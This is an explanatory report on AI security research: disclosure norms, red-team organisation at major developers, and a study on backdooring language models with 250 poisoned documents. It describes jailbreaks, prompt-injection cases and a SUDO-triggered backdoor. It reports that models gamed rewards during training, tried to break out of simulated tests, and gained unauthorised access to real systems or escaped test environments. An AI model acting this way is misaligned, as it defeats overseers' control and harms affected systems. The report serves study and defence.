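# How AI security research is organised: in-house labs, universities, government testers and disclosure

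## What AI security research is and who does it

AI security research is the study of how people can attack, misuse or steal AI systems, and how to defend against this. Much of it now concerns large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers pay particular attention to models from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems. The field took its practices from software security, where people have been working out since the late 1980s how to handle security flaws that outsiders find in a product. Those practices only partly apply to AI.

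### What attackers go after

An early study by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorted attacks on machine learning by what the attacker does. The attacker can change the inputs, tamper with the model or its training data, steal the model or the data, or exploit bugs in the surrounding software. These categories still work for language models.

Attacks on a model's behaviour work by changing its inputs. Developers train models to refuse some requests and put filters around them, and these measures are called safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, such as a request for bomb-making instructions presented as a scene from a novel. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so the attacker doesn't need a new trick for each one. A prompt injection places hostile instructions in material that the system reads while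 doing a task. For example, an email might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and an assistant that summarises the email may carry it out. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak.

An attack on training data starts before the model is trained. The attacker puts documents on the open web, hoping that a developer will collect them and that a model trained on them will misbehave whenever a chosen phrase appears in its input.

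One example of an attack on secrecy is the 2019 case known as Proof Pudding. The security company Proofpoint's email filter gave out a score with each classification, and with enough messages and scores an attacker could build a copy of the filter and practise on it. The remedy was to give out less information. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes this as the first problem caused by a machine-learning model to get a number in CVE, the public numbering system for known software vulnerabilities. Bugs in the surrounding software are the most ordinary kind of security problem. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two code libraries that developers use to build and run models, have their own CVE entries, as web browsers do.

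### How software security handles a bug

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker can exploit to cause harm. The standard way to deal with one is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected company first and publishes after an agreed time for repair. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes this process in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which it wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies.

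When a researcher finds a security hole in a browser, she checks the maker's disclosure policy for where to report it and what kinds of testing the company allows. She then sends a private report, ideally with a small demonstration that the bug is real. CISA advises the company to respond within a set time, such as two or three business days, then judge the severity, write a fix and give it to her to check. A numbering authority, often the company itself, assigns the bug a CVE number, and the CVE record gives the root cause and a severity score. The company then publishes an advisory that anyone can read without logging in, so that customers know to install the patch.

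Both sides agree to keep quiet until the advisory appears, which is called an embargo. Its length has long been disputed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for bugs in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days. If a fix reaches users by then, the team publishes the details 30 days later. If not, it publishes at the deadline, with up to 14 days' grace when a patch is about to ship. For bugs that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* gives a shorter default of 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor.

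Google Project Zero (2019), a page that the team still updates, explains why the team adopted a 90-day disclosure deadline. For over a decade, its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. Such delays are dangerous because attackers often find the same bugs independently. By July 2025, the team had recorded 2,131 reports under the 90-day rule. Vendors had fixed 95.5% of the bugs in time, and the remaining 95 had become public without a patch. These are the team's own figures, and a vendor may well move faster for Google than for a student. The team still sets these deadlines, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists bugs that it reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

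When a vendor refuses to fix a bug, Project Zero publishes the details immediately, reasoning that a bug that isn't a security problem doesn't need to be kept secret. This gives the vendor a reason to examine the report carefully.

### Where the institutions came from

A coordination centre is a neutral body that passes a report to every affected vendor and manages the embargo. The oldest is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread through the early internet in November 1988, and Communications of the ACM dates the founding of the response team to 14 November. DARPA (1988), the Pentagon research agency that paid for the team, announced it in December. It argued that computers and networks had become too varied for any one organisation to keep the needed experts in house, so somebody had to maintain a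 list of experts to call.

The numbering system came a decade later. According to the CVE Program's *History*, David Mann and Steven Christey of the MITRE Corporation proposed a common list in January 1999, and the list opened to the public that September with 321 entries. At its 25th anniversary, the program had over 400 numbering authorities in 40 countries, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*.

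A company's published channel for reports is called a bug bounty if the company pays for valid reports, and a disclosure programme if it doesn't. Duo's oral history *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* traces bounties back to 1983, when the software firm Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system. Netscape offered cash and merchandise for security bugs in 1995, but the idea became popular only about nine years later, when Mozilla began to pay $500 for critical ones. Mozilla's staff had to explain why bug finders should get money when other volunteers got none, and part of their answer was that criminals were already buying bugs. The researcher Charlie Miller's experience is a better argument for paying. He took two attacks on Apple's Safari browser to a hacking contest whose rules let him win with only one. He saw no personal gain in reporting the other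 and won with it a year later, which left Safari users exposed in the meantime.

Bounty payments don't remove researchers' legal risk. Probing somebody else's computers can break anti-hacking law even when the motive is good. In *Hacking the Law*, Elazari (2018) surveyed bounty terms and found that some companies left this risk with the people they had invited to test. The remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. In March 2018 the file-storage company Dropbox made such a promise and offered its text as a template. Dropbox's *Protecting Security Researchers* cites decades of lawsuits, threats and referrals to the authorities. CyberScoop reported that Elazari had also persuaded Dropbox to pledge not to bring claims under US digital copyright law.

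AI developers were late to protect outside researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviewed seven leading developers of generative AI and found that none gave these researchers comprehensive protection. That review is now old, and HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounties for others, has since published a standard safe harbour for AI testing, which protects researchers only where a developer adopts it.

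### Where AI breaks the procedure

Cattell and colleagues point out that everybody expects a model to be wrong some of the time. The software procedure therefore doesn't fit models well, because it is built for bugs that are either present or absent. In their example of a spam filter, a report of one missed message is nearly worthless, and even thousands of missed messages may lead only to an update of the training data, but a method for getting messages past the filter at will is very valuable. Some outputs are also unacceptable to a developer even once. A useful report on a model therefore has to resemble a measurement, with the number of attempts, the number of successes and the version. The version can be the hardest part, since users of a hosted model often can't tell when the developer has changed it, and once the developer has repaired the model, no outsider can reproduce the finding.

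Developers also train on similar data by similar methods, and a prompt that jailbreaks one company's model will sometimes jailbreak another's. Software has a similar problem when many products contain the same faulty component, but there a coordinator can ask who uses it. Two language models may share a weakness without sharing any code, so a coordinator has to try the attack on each model to learn which ones are vulnerable. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that as more parties become involved, coordination quickly gets harder and leaks become more likely.

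CSET also found that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often work only partly, are expensive or reduce performance. The developer may have to retrain the model, change its design or narrow the product's purpose, and a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next. A 90-day embargo is meant to allow time for a fix, so its purpose is much less clear when the fix will be only partial. CSET concluded that disclosures should put more weight on stopgap measures and should inform users as well as vendors. It also judged that attacks on machine learning were brittle and had done little harm outside the laboratory. That judgement is now a poor guide to language models, because some of the obstacles it rested on, such as changing light and redundant sensors, hinder attacks on cameras but not typed prompts.

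Finally, a harmful output may not involve a vulnerability as software security defines the term. The CVE system counts a weakness as a vulnerability if exploiting it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means that secrets leak, someone alters the system or its data, or the service goes down. A jailbroken chatbot can explain how to make a nerve agent without any of these happening. The US statute quoted in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* is broader, covering any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help to defeat a "security control". A jailbreak would qualify if a model's training to refuse is a security control, but the quoted wording doesn't settle whether it is.

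### Flaws, vulnerabilities and jailbreaks

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a broader term, "flaw", to cover such cases. They define it as "any unexpected model behavior" that is "outside of the defined intent and scope of ...". Intent is the system's stated purpose, and scope is the boundaries of its use, including limitations the developer has already admitted. Both belong in the model card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a model.

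A bug in LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, was both a flaw and a vulnerability. LangChain had a component for arithmetic that sent the user's question to a model and ran the short piece of Python code the model returned. An attacker could word the question so that the model returned hostile code, which the component would then run on the application developer's machine. Running an attacker's commands is plainly outside the component's intended purpose, so this is a flaw. It is also a vulnerability, recorded as CVE-2023-29374, because it gives the attacker a way to read, change or destroy what is on the machine.

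The other case is Google's photo software, which in 2015 labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Cattell and colleagues class this as a systematic error that came from biases in the data. Given what a photo labeller is for, this is clearly a flaw. But the CVE system does not cover it, because there was no attacker, no data leaked and nothing stopped working.

A jailbreak is an input, while flaws and vulnerabilities are properties of the system. A successful jailbreak exposes a flaw if the developer has said the model should refuse the request. Whether it also exposes a vulnerability depends largely on what the model can access. The same is true of prompt injection. According to Cattell and colleagues, Microsoft's bounty excluded prompt injections unless they reached privileged information belonging to other users.

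A weakness of this definition is that the developer writes the intent and scope. By writing "no protections, prompt injection out of scope" in a model card, a developer can reclassify a whole family of flaws as documented behaviour. To address this, Cattell and colleagues proposed a clause that brings widespread uses into scope even if the developer never planned for them, and an independent panel to hear appeals when a developer rejects a report. The word "unexpected" also fits jailbreaks poorly, since every developer expects them. It seems better to drop the word and define a flaw as any model behaviour outside the system's stated intent and scope.

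### The actors

CERT/CC distinguishes five roles in handling a software vulnerability: the finder, the reporter, the vendor, the deployer who installs the patch, and the coordinator. A frontier developer that runs its model on its own computers is both vendor and deployer. It can change the model for all its users overnight, and outsiders must rely on its account of what it changed.

Within a company, a red team often finds the weaknesses. A red team is a group that attacks its own organisation's or a client's system to find weaknesses before attackers do; Microsoft has a well-known one. Researchers outside the company include academics, independent researchers, government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and contracted evaluators, which developers engage to test their models. Contracted work may come with a non-disclosure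 agreement (NDA), which forbids a researcher to reveal findings without permission. Companies also voluntarily exchange knowledge of attacks with each other and with governments, a practice called information sharing. They send authorities incident reports, which are accounts of harm or security breaches, often because a law requires it.

| Actor | What it can see | What it wants | What it can compel |
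|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's security staff and red team | Model internals, usage records, unreleased versions | A product that is safe enough to ship | Repairs, if management agrees |
| Universities and think tanks | Public products, downloadable models, any access a developer grants | Publications, funding, influence on policy | Nothing, but they can publish |
| Government testing institutes | Models that developers share, some before release | Early knowledge of dangers to the public | Little; access rests mainly on agreements |
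| Contracted evaluators | Whatever the contract allows | Fees, further contracts, a name for independence | The terms of the contract |
| Independent researchers | The public product | Money, credit, a fix | Nothing, but they can set a deadline and publish |
| Coordination centres, such as CERT/CC, which now also takes AI cases | Reports from finders, replies from vendors | A fix from every affected vendor before the details come out | Nothing, but they can publish |
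| Regulators | Incident reports and company filings | Compliance with the law | Reports and penalties, where a statute provides for them |

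## How in-house AI security teams are organised

An AI company's security staff and red team rely on their employer to act on what they find. Their influence depends on who manages them, when developers involve them, who has to fix the problems they find, and whether the company can release the product despite those problems.

AI companies commonly organise their security teams in three ways. A central red team, independent of the product teams, serves all of a company's products. A security group inside the research division works beside the people who train the models. A product-security team, whose main job is ordinary software, takes on AI as well. A large company may use more than one arrangement. Google, for example, has both a central AI red team and security groups in its research division.

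| | Central red team | Group in the research division | Product-security team that also covers AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Microsoft's AI Red Team | Google DeepMind's Agentic Red Team | NVIDIA comes closest |
| Reports to | Managers outside the product teams | The research division's security managers | Managers of product security |
| When it comes in | Before release, for products rated high-risk | During design, before formal reviews | During the product's risk assessment |
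| Who must act | The product team | The developers of the model or agent | The product's engineers |
| Power over a release | Its findings go to the release reviewers | It helps to set the release criteria | Its findings feed into the decision |

### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. At first the team looked for conventional security holes and inputs that fool classifiers. The team's founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, recalls in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that its tools and procedures stopped working when it got early access to GPT-4, and the team had to start again. He says its members include security engineers and experts in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology.

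*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team carried out on more than 100 products from 2021 to October 2024. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants, 15%, so about three-quarters were software built around a model. The team has since become much busier, with more than 100 operations in 2025 alone, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*.

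Microsoft's red team is independent of the product teams. According to the company's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), it manually red-teams the models and products that Microsoft has designated high-risk. Developers generally test everything else themselves, and launch reviewers look at the results. The developers can use automated tools such as PyRIT, the red team's open-source toolkit.

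The central team therefore sees only a small part of what Microsoft ships. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about 25 for every operation the red team ran in 2025. One operation can cover several products, but Microsoft probably released most products on the basis of their developers' own tests. This makes the risk rating important, and it seems to start with the developers too. Employees answer a short set of factual questions about their product, and the system routes them to the matching requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks to this step.

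Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the mitigations. They don't describe the red team as having any power to stop a release. Separate assessment teams review test results at release checkpoints. A Responsible AI Council, led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer, sits above those teams. Microsoft has also promised to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk in a highly capable model that it can't sufficiently mitigate, though its own management judges what is sufficient.

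Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, went through this process in 2026. The staff who review sensitive uses and the red team listed the main risks, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. Cowork's own developers, rather than the red team, then ran the evaluations that Microsoft reports. The developers also added safeguards, such as asking for the user's approval before the agent sends or changes anything. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in March and made it generally available in June.

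### The threat-model scheme

The red team describes every attack in the same terms, whether it involves a stolen password or a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. One of the five published case studies applies these terms to an old type of bug in an application that processes videos with generative AI.

- The system is the whole product or model under test. Here it was the video application, including the ordinary software around the model.
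- The actor is the person whom the testers imitate. This can be a criminal or an ordinary user who sets off a failure by accident. Here it was a hostile user.
- Tactics are the stages of an attack, and techniques are the methods for each stage. Where possible, the team takes their names from ATT&CK and ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogues of attacks on computer systems and on machine learning. In this case the testers scanned the application's services (reconnaissance), exploited one that was open to the public (initial access) and gained rights that a user shouldn't have (privilege escalation).
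- The procedure is the exact series of steps, which lets somebody else repeat the attack. The testers scanned the services, made a malicious playlist file of the kind that lists where to fetch the pieces of a video, sent it to the application and watched the replies for details of internal systems.
- The weakness is what makes the attack possible. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. This allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to machines that the attacker can't reach directly.
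- The impact is the harm that follows. A user could potentially reach the company's internal resources and gain further privileges.

The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The isolation would also limit the damage from future bugs in FFmpeg.

The scheme also covers cases with no attacker. In another case study, the actor is a distressed user, the weakness is poor safety training and the possible impact is harm to the user's mental health. A company can use the weakness to work out who has to fix the problem. In the FFmpeg case, it was the application's engineers, because the flaw was not in the model. However, the scheme does not record how often an attack succeeds, which matters little for the FFmpeg bug but a great deal for a jailbreak.

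### What the operations imply for staffing

Of the paper's several lessons on building a team, the most important is to test whole systems. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used a prompt injection to generate a script that ran those functions and extracted private user data. A group that tested only the model or only the conventional software could have missed this. The team needs both kinds of expertise or, failing that, two groups that work closely together.

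An in-house team has less need for people who can design mathematically sophisticated attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work just as well. One vision model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the testers wrote the same instructions on an image. Expertise in subjects like medicine and weapons was harder to replace. A language model can judge whether an answer contains hate speech, but the team had to ask specialists whether a technical answer was dangerous.

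Microsoft also separates red teaming from benchmarking, which means running a fixed set of tests and comparing scores. Partner teams run the safety benchmarks so that the red team can look for harms that no benchmark covers yet. New benchmarks can then cover the harms the red team finds.

A single test before launch is not enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend "break-fix cycles", which are repeated rounds of attack and repair. Microsoft used them for its small Phi-3 models. A company that works this way has to keep engineers available after the first report and leave time for another round, which is hard if it has already announced a launch date.

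### Google's central team and its research groups

Google's central AI Red Team works more like an opponent for the company's defenders. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes exercises that begin with an imagined attacker who has particular abilities and a goal. The AI specialists often work with Google's traditional red team, which might break into an internal system to reach an AI pipeline. The testers may attack only systems that Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns and manages. They may not bribe or threaten anyone, and they use artificial accounts instead of real customer data.

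They also keep a detailed log, which helps the defenders tell an exercise from a real attack and check afterwards what they missed. The team then reports the attack to the relevant teams. Fabian and Rosenblatt do not say that those teams must act on the report, or mention any power to hold back a release.

The central team's task is also widening. Fabian (2026) argues in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* that attackers who use AI agents are now defenders' biggest blind spot, and that red teams should build their own agents to imitate these attackers.

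The main repair for a weakness in the model itself is often more training. Researchers who work beside the people training the model can attack it and feed the results straight back. Google DeepMind (2025) described both an automated system for attacking Gemini, Google's main language model, and a Security and Privacy Research team that specialises in protecting the company's models. Hansen (2025) told Congress on Google's behalf that the company trains Gemini on a large set of realistic attacks so that the model learns to ignore malicious instructions while still doing what the user asked.

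The Agentic Red Team, part of DeepMind's security organisation, brings this approach closer to products. Google's job advertisement *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026) says the team's mission is to eliminate the period in which new AI capabilities outpace traditional security reviews. Its engineers advise developers during design, long before the formal review. They also turn attacks found by hand into automated tests for later models and maintain a library of attacks for setting release criteria. An advertisement for the team's leader, reposted as Teal's *Security Lead, Agentic Red Team*, describes a more limited role, working with product managers and Google's security staff to "influence launch criteria". Both advertisements describe the work Google wants done, which may differ from what the team does.

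This arrangement makes early repairs much easier, but it also makes the team somewhat less independent. An engineer who helped to design an agent's defences may be a poor judge of whether they are good enough. The division of labour may also be a weak point. According to the same advertisement, the team concentrates on models and agents and relies on Google Core, another part of the company, for basic protection of the surrounding systems. Attacks like the one Microsoft's testers built from prompts and internal functions cross this boundary, so the groups on each side have to share what they know.

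### NVIDIA, Anthropic and OpenAI

NVIDIA, which makes most of its money from chips but also publishes models, comes closest to having a product-security team that covers AI. In 2023, it described its AI red team as a mixture of offensive security professionals and data scientists. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* describes a detailed assessment of each product, including its architecture, and the company calls red teaming by humans a critical part of its decisions to release models. That suggests influence over a release, though not necessarily a veto. The product's engineers presumably make the repairs, as in ordinary product security. The structure may be changing, as Internet Info Agency (2026), a minor outlet drawing on job postings, reported that NVIDIA was forming another team to assess the safety of AI agents before deployment.

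Anthropic divides the work by type of danger. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* separates security, which protects models from theft and tampering, from safeguards, which prevent dangerous use. Alignment and policy are further areas, and many of the roadmap's goals need people from several departments. Anthropic also has a Frontier Red Team, which tests what new models can do in dangerous fields such as hacking.

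In 2026 Anthropic's security staff briefly had far more power than this division of labour suggests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a company-wide drive that the security team began directing in early April. The drive took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work.

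Anthropic gave three reasons for the drive: its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older monitoring couldn't handle, and it was adding new infrastructure very quickly. During the drive, it cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Most teams had met their criteria by early summer. Anthropic disclosed all this on 31 August, but ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported the transfer of engineers as if it were still going on.

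This is the clearest published case of security work delaying products at an AI developer. But the measure was temporary and needed the whole company's backing, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's security team can stop an individual release in normal times.

OpenAI has conducted some of its release reviews jointly with Microsoft. In 2023, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes the two companies had established in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go through a review before its first release or later deployment. GPT-4 was among the models reviewed. A board like this adds a step between testers and product managers while a finding can still delay the launch.

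### From a finding to a retest

The published account of the video application ends with the repair and does not describe a retest. That omission matters little for an outdated program, since engineers can check which version is running. A repaired model needs to be retested, because a filter that stops one harmful prompt may let through a slightly different one.

Microsoft describes in more detail how it tested MAI-Image-1, a text-to-image model it launched in autumn 2025. The team first tested the model without external safeguards and found that some hostile prompts, especially jailbreaks, produced harmful images. It then turned on filters that check the prompt and the finished image, and tested again with its own collection of hostile prompts. A small number of images still needed a closer look, so the team added more detectors. In the next round, on a public benchmarking platform, the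 improved safeguards blocked additional images, and the team judged the remaining cases highly ambiguous.

A separate check for child safety found that the model sometimes drew children when the prompt hadn't asked for them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". The team changed the sensitivity of the safeguards to make such pictures rarer. This also blocked some harmless pictures, but the team accepted this because the risk concerned children.

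When the successor, MAI-Image-2, was nearly ready, the team kept the same basic safeguards and reviewed more than 2,000 generated images by hand. It found very few that might be harmful, and no pattern among them.

Microsoft's account describes the order of the work clearly but gives few figures. It omits the number of jailbreaks the team tried on MAI-Image-1 and the share that succeeded before and after each repair, so readers can't tell how much difference the extra detectors made.

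### What insiders can do and what they miss

The strongest argument for in-house teams is access. Microsoft's testers could remove an image model's safeguards and see how it behaved without them. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun to game its rewards during training, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. Its researchers later trained a model on 80 flawed training environments to study the effects, and that model tried to break out of simulated test systems far more readily than the company's public models. An outsider with access only to a finished product could not have restarted the training or run the experiment.

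In-house teams' access also helps them investigate flaws that others find. External researchers discovered that an attacker could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. Only Microsoft could investigate whether anyone had exploited the flaw. It searched more than 90 million other security records, found no evidence of harm to customers and repaired the logging.

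Insiders can also act quickly, at least when managers want them to. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and returned them to use only after repairing them. An outside body would have struggled to impose a month's delay on such a central part of the business.

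But the same episode shows how commercial speed can weaken internal checks. Anthropic had been producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't attribute these dismissals to commercial pressure, and they could have been honest mistakes by overloaded staff, but a company racing to train its next model is likely to overload its staff.

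In-house teams can also overlook a whole area. Anthropic's security drive didn't properly cover evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. On 30 July 2026 it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a third party's misconfigured test environment left the models connected to the internet. For most evaluations, Anthropic had only run automated checks on a sample of the records afterwards.

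In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, cites Anthropic's statement that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is hard to prove, but Anthropic confirms that a disclosure by OpenAI prompted its investigation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, another gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this problem in its own risk report, which counts in favour of its internal reviews, though the report came out months after the gap had closed.

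### What outsiders cannot verify

Companies choose which results to publish. Bullwinkel and colleagues present five case studies from more than 80 operations and don't name the video application or the vision model. They don't report how many serious flaws the team found, how long repairs took or how many products Microsoft released with known flaws unfixed. Some secrecy is justified because details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but publishing totals would be much less dangerous. Google's Project Zero, also a company team, publishes how many of its reports vendors fixed on time, although most of those bugs are in other companies' products, so slow repairs mostly reflect badly on those companies rather than on Google.

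The missing totals matter most for judging whether a red team can delay a release. If a team has never delayed one, developers may be fixing everything in time, or managers may be ignoring the team. An outsider can't tell which without seeing the findings and their dates. Outsiders also can't check whether a company has kept a promise to pause, because they see a pause only if the company announces it.

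Even published test results can be hard to interpret. For Copilot Cowork, Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to jailbreaks and prompt injection without giving a figure or a clear point of comparison. In the same report, Microsoft acknowledges that its own researchers found serious problems with common red-teaming metrics and with using one model to grade another. Outsiders would need the prompts, the grading rules and the model version to judge whether these problems affect a particular result.

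An independent review can fill some of these gaps if the company gives the reviewers access to its records. After its models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI published a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. ITPro noted that Anthropic was still only planning such a review at the end of August.

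## Links with universities and think tanks

AI developers have models, computing power and records of how people use their products. University researchers have expertise that developers want, students to help with the work and, usually, the freedom to publish what they find. They exchange these resources through grants, fellowships, access to models, shared staff, joint papers and start-ups. Governments and charities also pay academics to study attacks. Think tanks mostly use other people's findings to advise governments or grade companies.

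### What each side gives and gets

With a grant, a funder gets research on a subject it cares about, and the university gets salaries, equipment and publications. Many projects have several funders. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Gal and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that uses malicious patches in images to hijack AI agents that operate a computer. The UK's AI Security Institute gave one of the researchers a "Fast Grant", and a British government fellowship funded another. The acknowledgements also list nearly twenty companies and institutes, including Google, NVIDIA, Bosch and Merck, but not what each one gave. Such a list doesn't show whether any funder helped choose the subject.

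Charities can fund work that concerns every developer's models. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is supporting a project at Oxford until June 2027, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems*. Adel Bibi and Phil Torr are studying how well attacks carry over between vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and how malicious instructions spread across systems. Developers will be able to use the published results without paying for the research.

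A fellowship funds a person rather than a project, so the holder usually has more choice of subject. Microsoft Research's AI & Society programme, for instance, supported Wesley Deng, a co-author of *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Heidari and colleagues, 2024). The company also gets to know someone it may later want to hire.

Access to models is often harder to get than money. Anyone can type prompts into a public chatbot, but researchers studying how attacks work during training need a model they can train. EleutherAI, a research group, has published its Pythia models with the training code and many intermediate versions, so outsiders can resume training partway through with different data. OpenAI has sold a fine-tuning service that trains a finished model further on customers' own examples, and academics have used it to study attacks. OpenAI learns about weaknesses in its product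 from this work, perhaps without having requested it. But a developer can withdraw this kind of access, and the Stanford review found that none of the seven companies it covered had comprehensive protection for outside researchers.

The cost of running large models also keeps many researchers outside industry from doing advanced safety work. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* therefore offers free time on 80 NVIDIA A100 chips, a tiny cluster by the standards of a frontier developer.

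Some research can be done without a developer's help. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026) describes GRIEF, a University of Maryland team's tool for testing inference engines, the programs that pass users' requests to a model and return its answers. GRIEF sends an engine many overlapping requests, as real users would, and looks for failures that don't appear when requests arrive one at a time. It found 16 vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source engines. The engines' developers confirmed 10, and four received CVE numbers. In some cases, one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. The study was still under review in July 2026, but the developers' confirmations are good evidence that most of the bugs are real.

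Dual posts are the closest tie. Yarin Gal and Xander Davies have each listed both the AI Security Institute and an Oxford research group as affiliations, and Javier Rando has listed Anthropic and ETH Zurich. Davies leads the institute's red team, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Dual posts give the outside employer current research skills and the university someone who knows how models behave before release. A double affiliation can also mean that a researcher changed jobs during a project. In either case, readers may find it hard to tell whose interests the researcher had in mind.

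### The joint poisoning study

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study of how many documents an attacker has to plant in a model's training data to change its behaviour. The team came from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science.

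They studied backdoors, which stay hidden until a chosen trigger phrase appears in the input, so ordinary tests can easily miss them. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need more poisoned documents for a larger model, which made large models look safer than small ones. For the largest model in this study, 0.1% would have been 260 million tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads.

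The researchers tested a fixed number of documents instead. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's text. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations three times, from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

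Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team chose this harmless effect because they could measure it during training, whereas many other backdoors can only be measured after fine-tuning.

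To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 excerpts of clean text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of what it wrote. A rise of more than 50 meant the writing had noticeably deteriorated.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text, about 600 times less than the 0.1% in earlier work. The backdoor became effective after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in every model, however much clean text the model had processed in between.

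Training from scratch is expensive, so the team used existing models to check whether the result depended on this particular attack. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. When the team continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

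They also tried a more dangerous backdoor when fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. This backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger followed them. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

The largest model the study trained from scratch is small beside current frontier models, and the trend may not continue in larger ones. The backdoors planted during initial training only made models produce gibberish or German, and behaviour such as writing insecure code may take more documents. The team also didn't test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a well-behaved assistant. An attacker who got 250 documents into a commercial model's training data would still have to get past that later training and any filters the developer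 uses.

The statement of contributions makes it possible to say who did what:

- **The Alan Turing Institute.** Ed Chapman, together with Davies, designed and ran the experiments that led to the central hypothesis. Chris Hicks was a senior adviser, and four colleagues helped with the design and analysis and ran additional experiments.
- **Anthropic.** Rando designed and ran the main experiments on the 72 models, with advice from Nicholas Carlini and Erik Jones. Carlini was also a senior adviser to the whole project.
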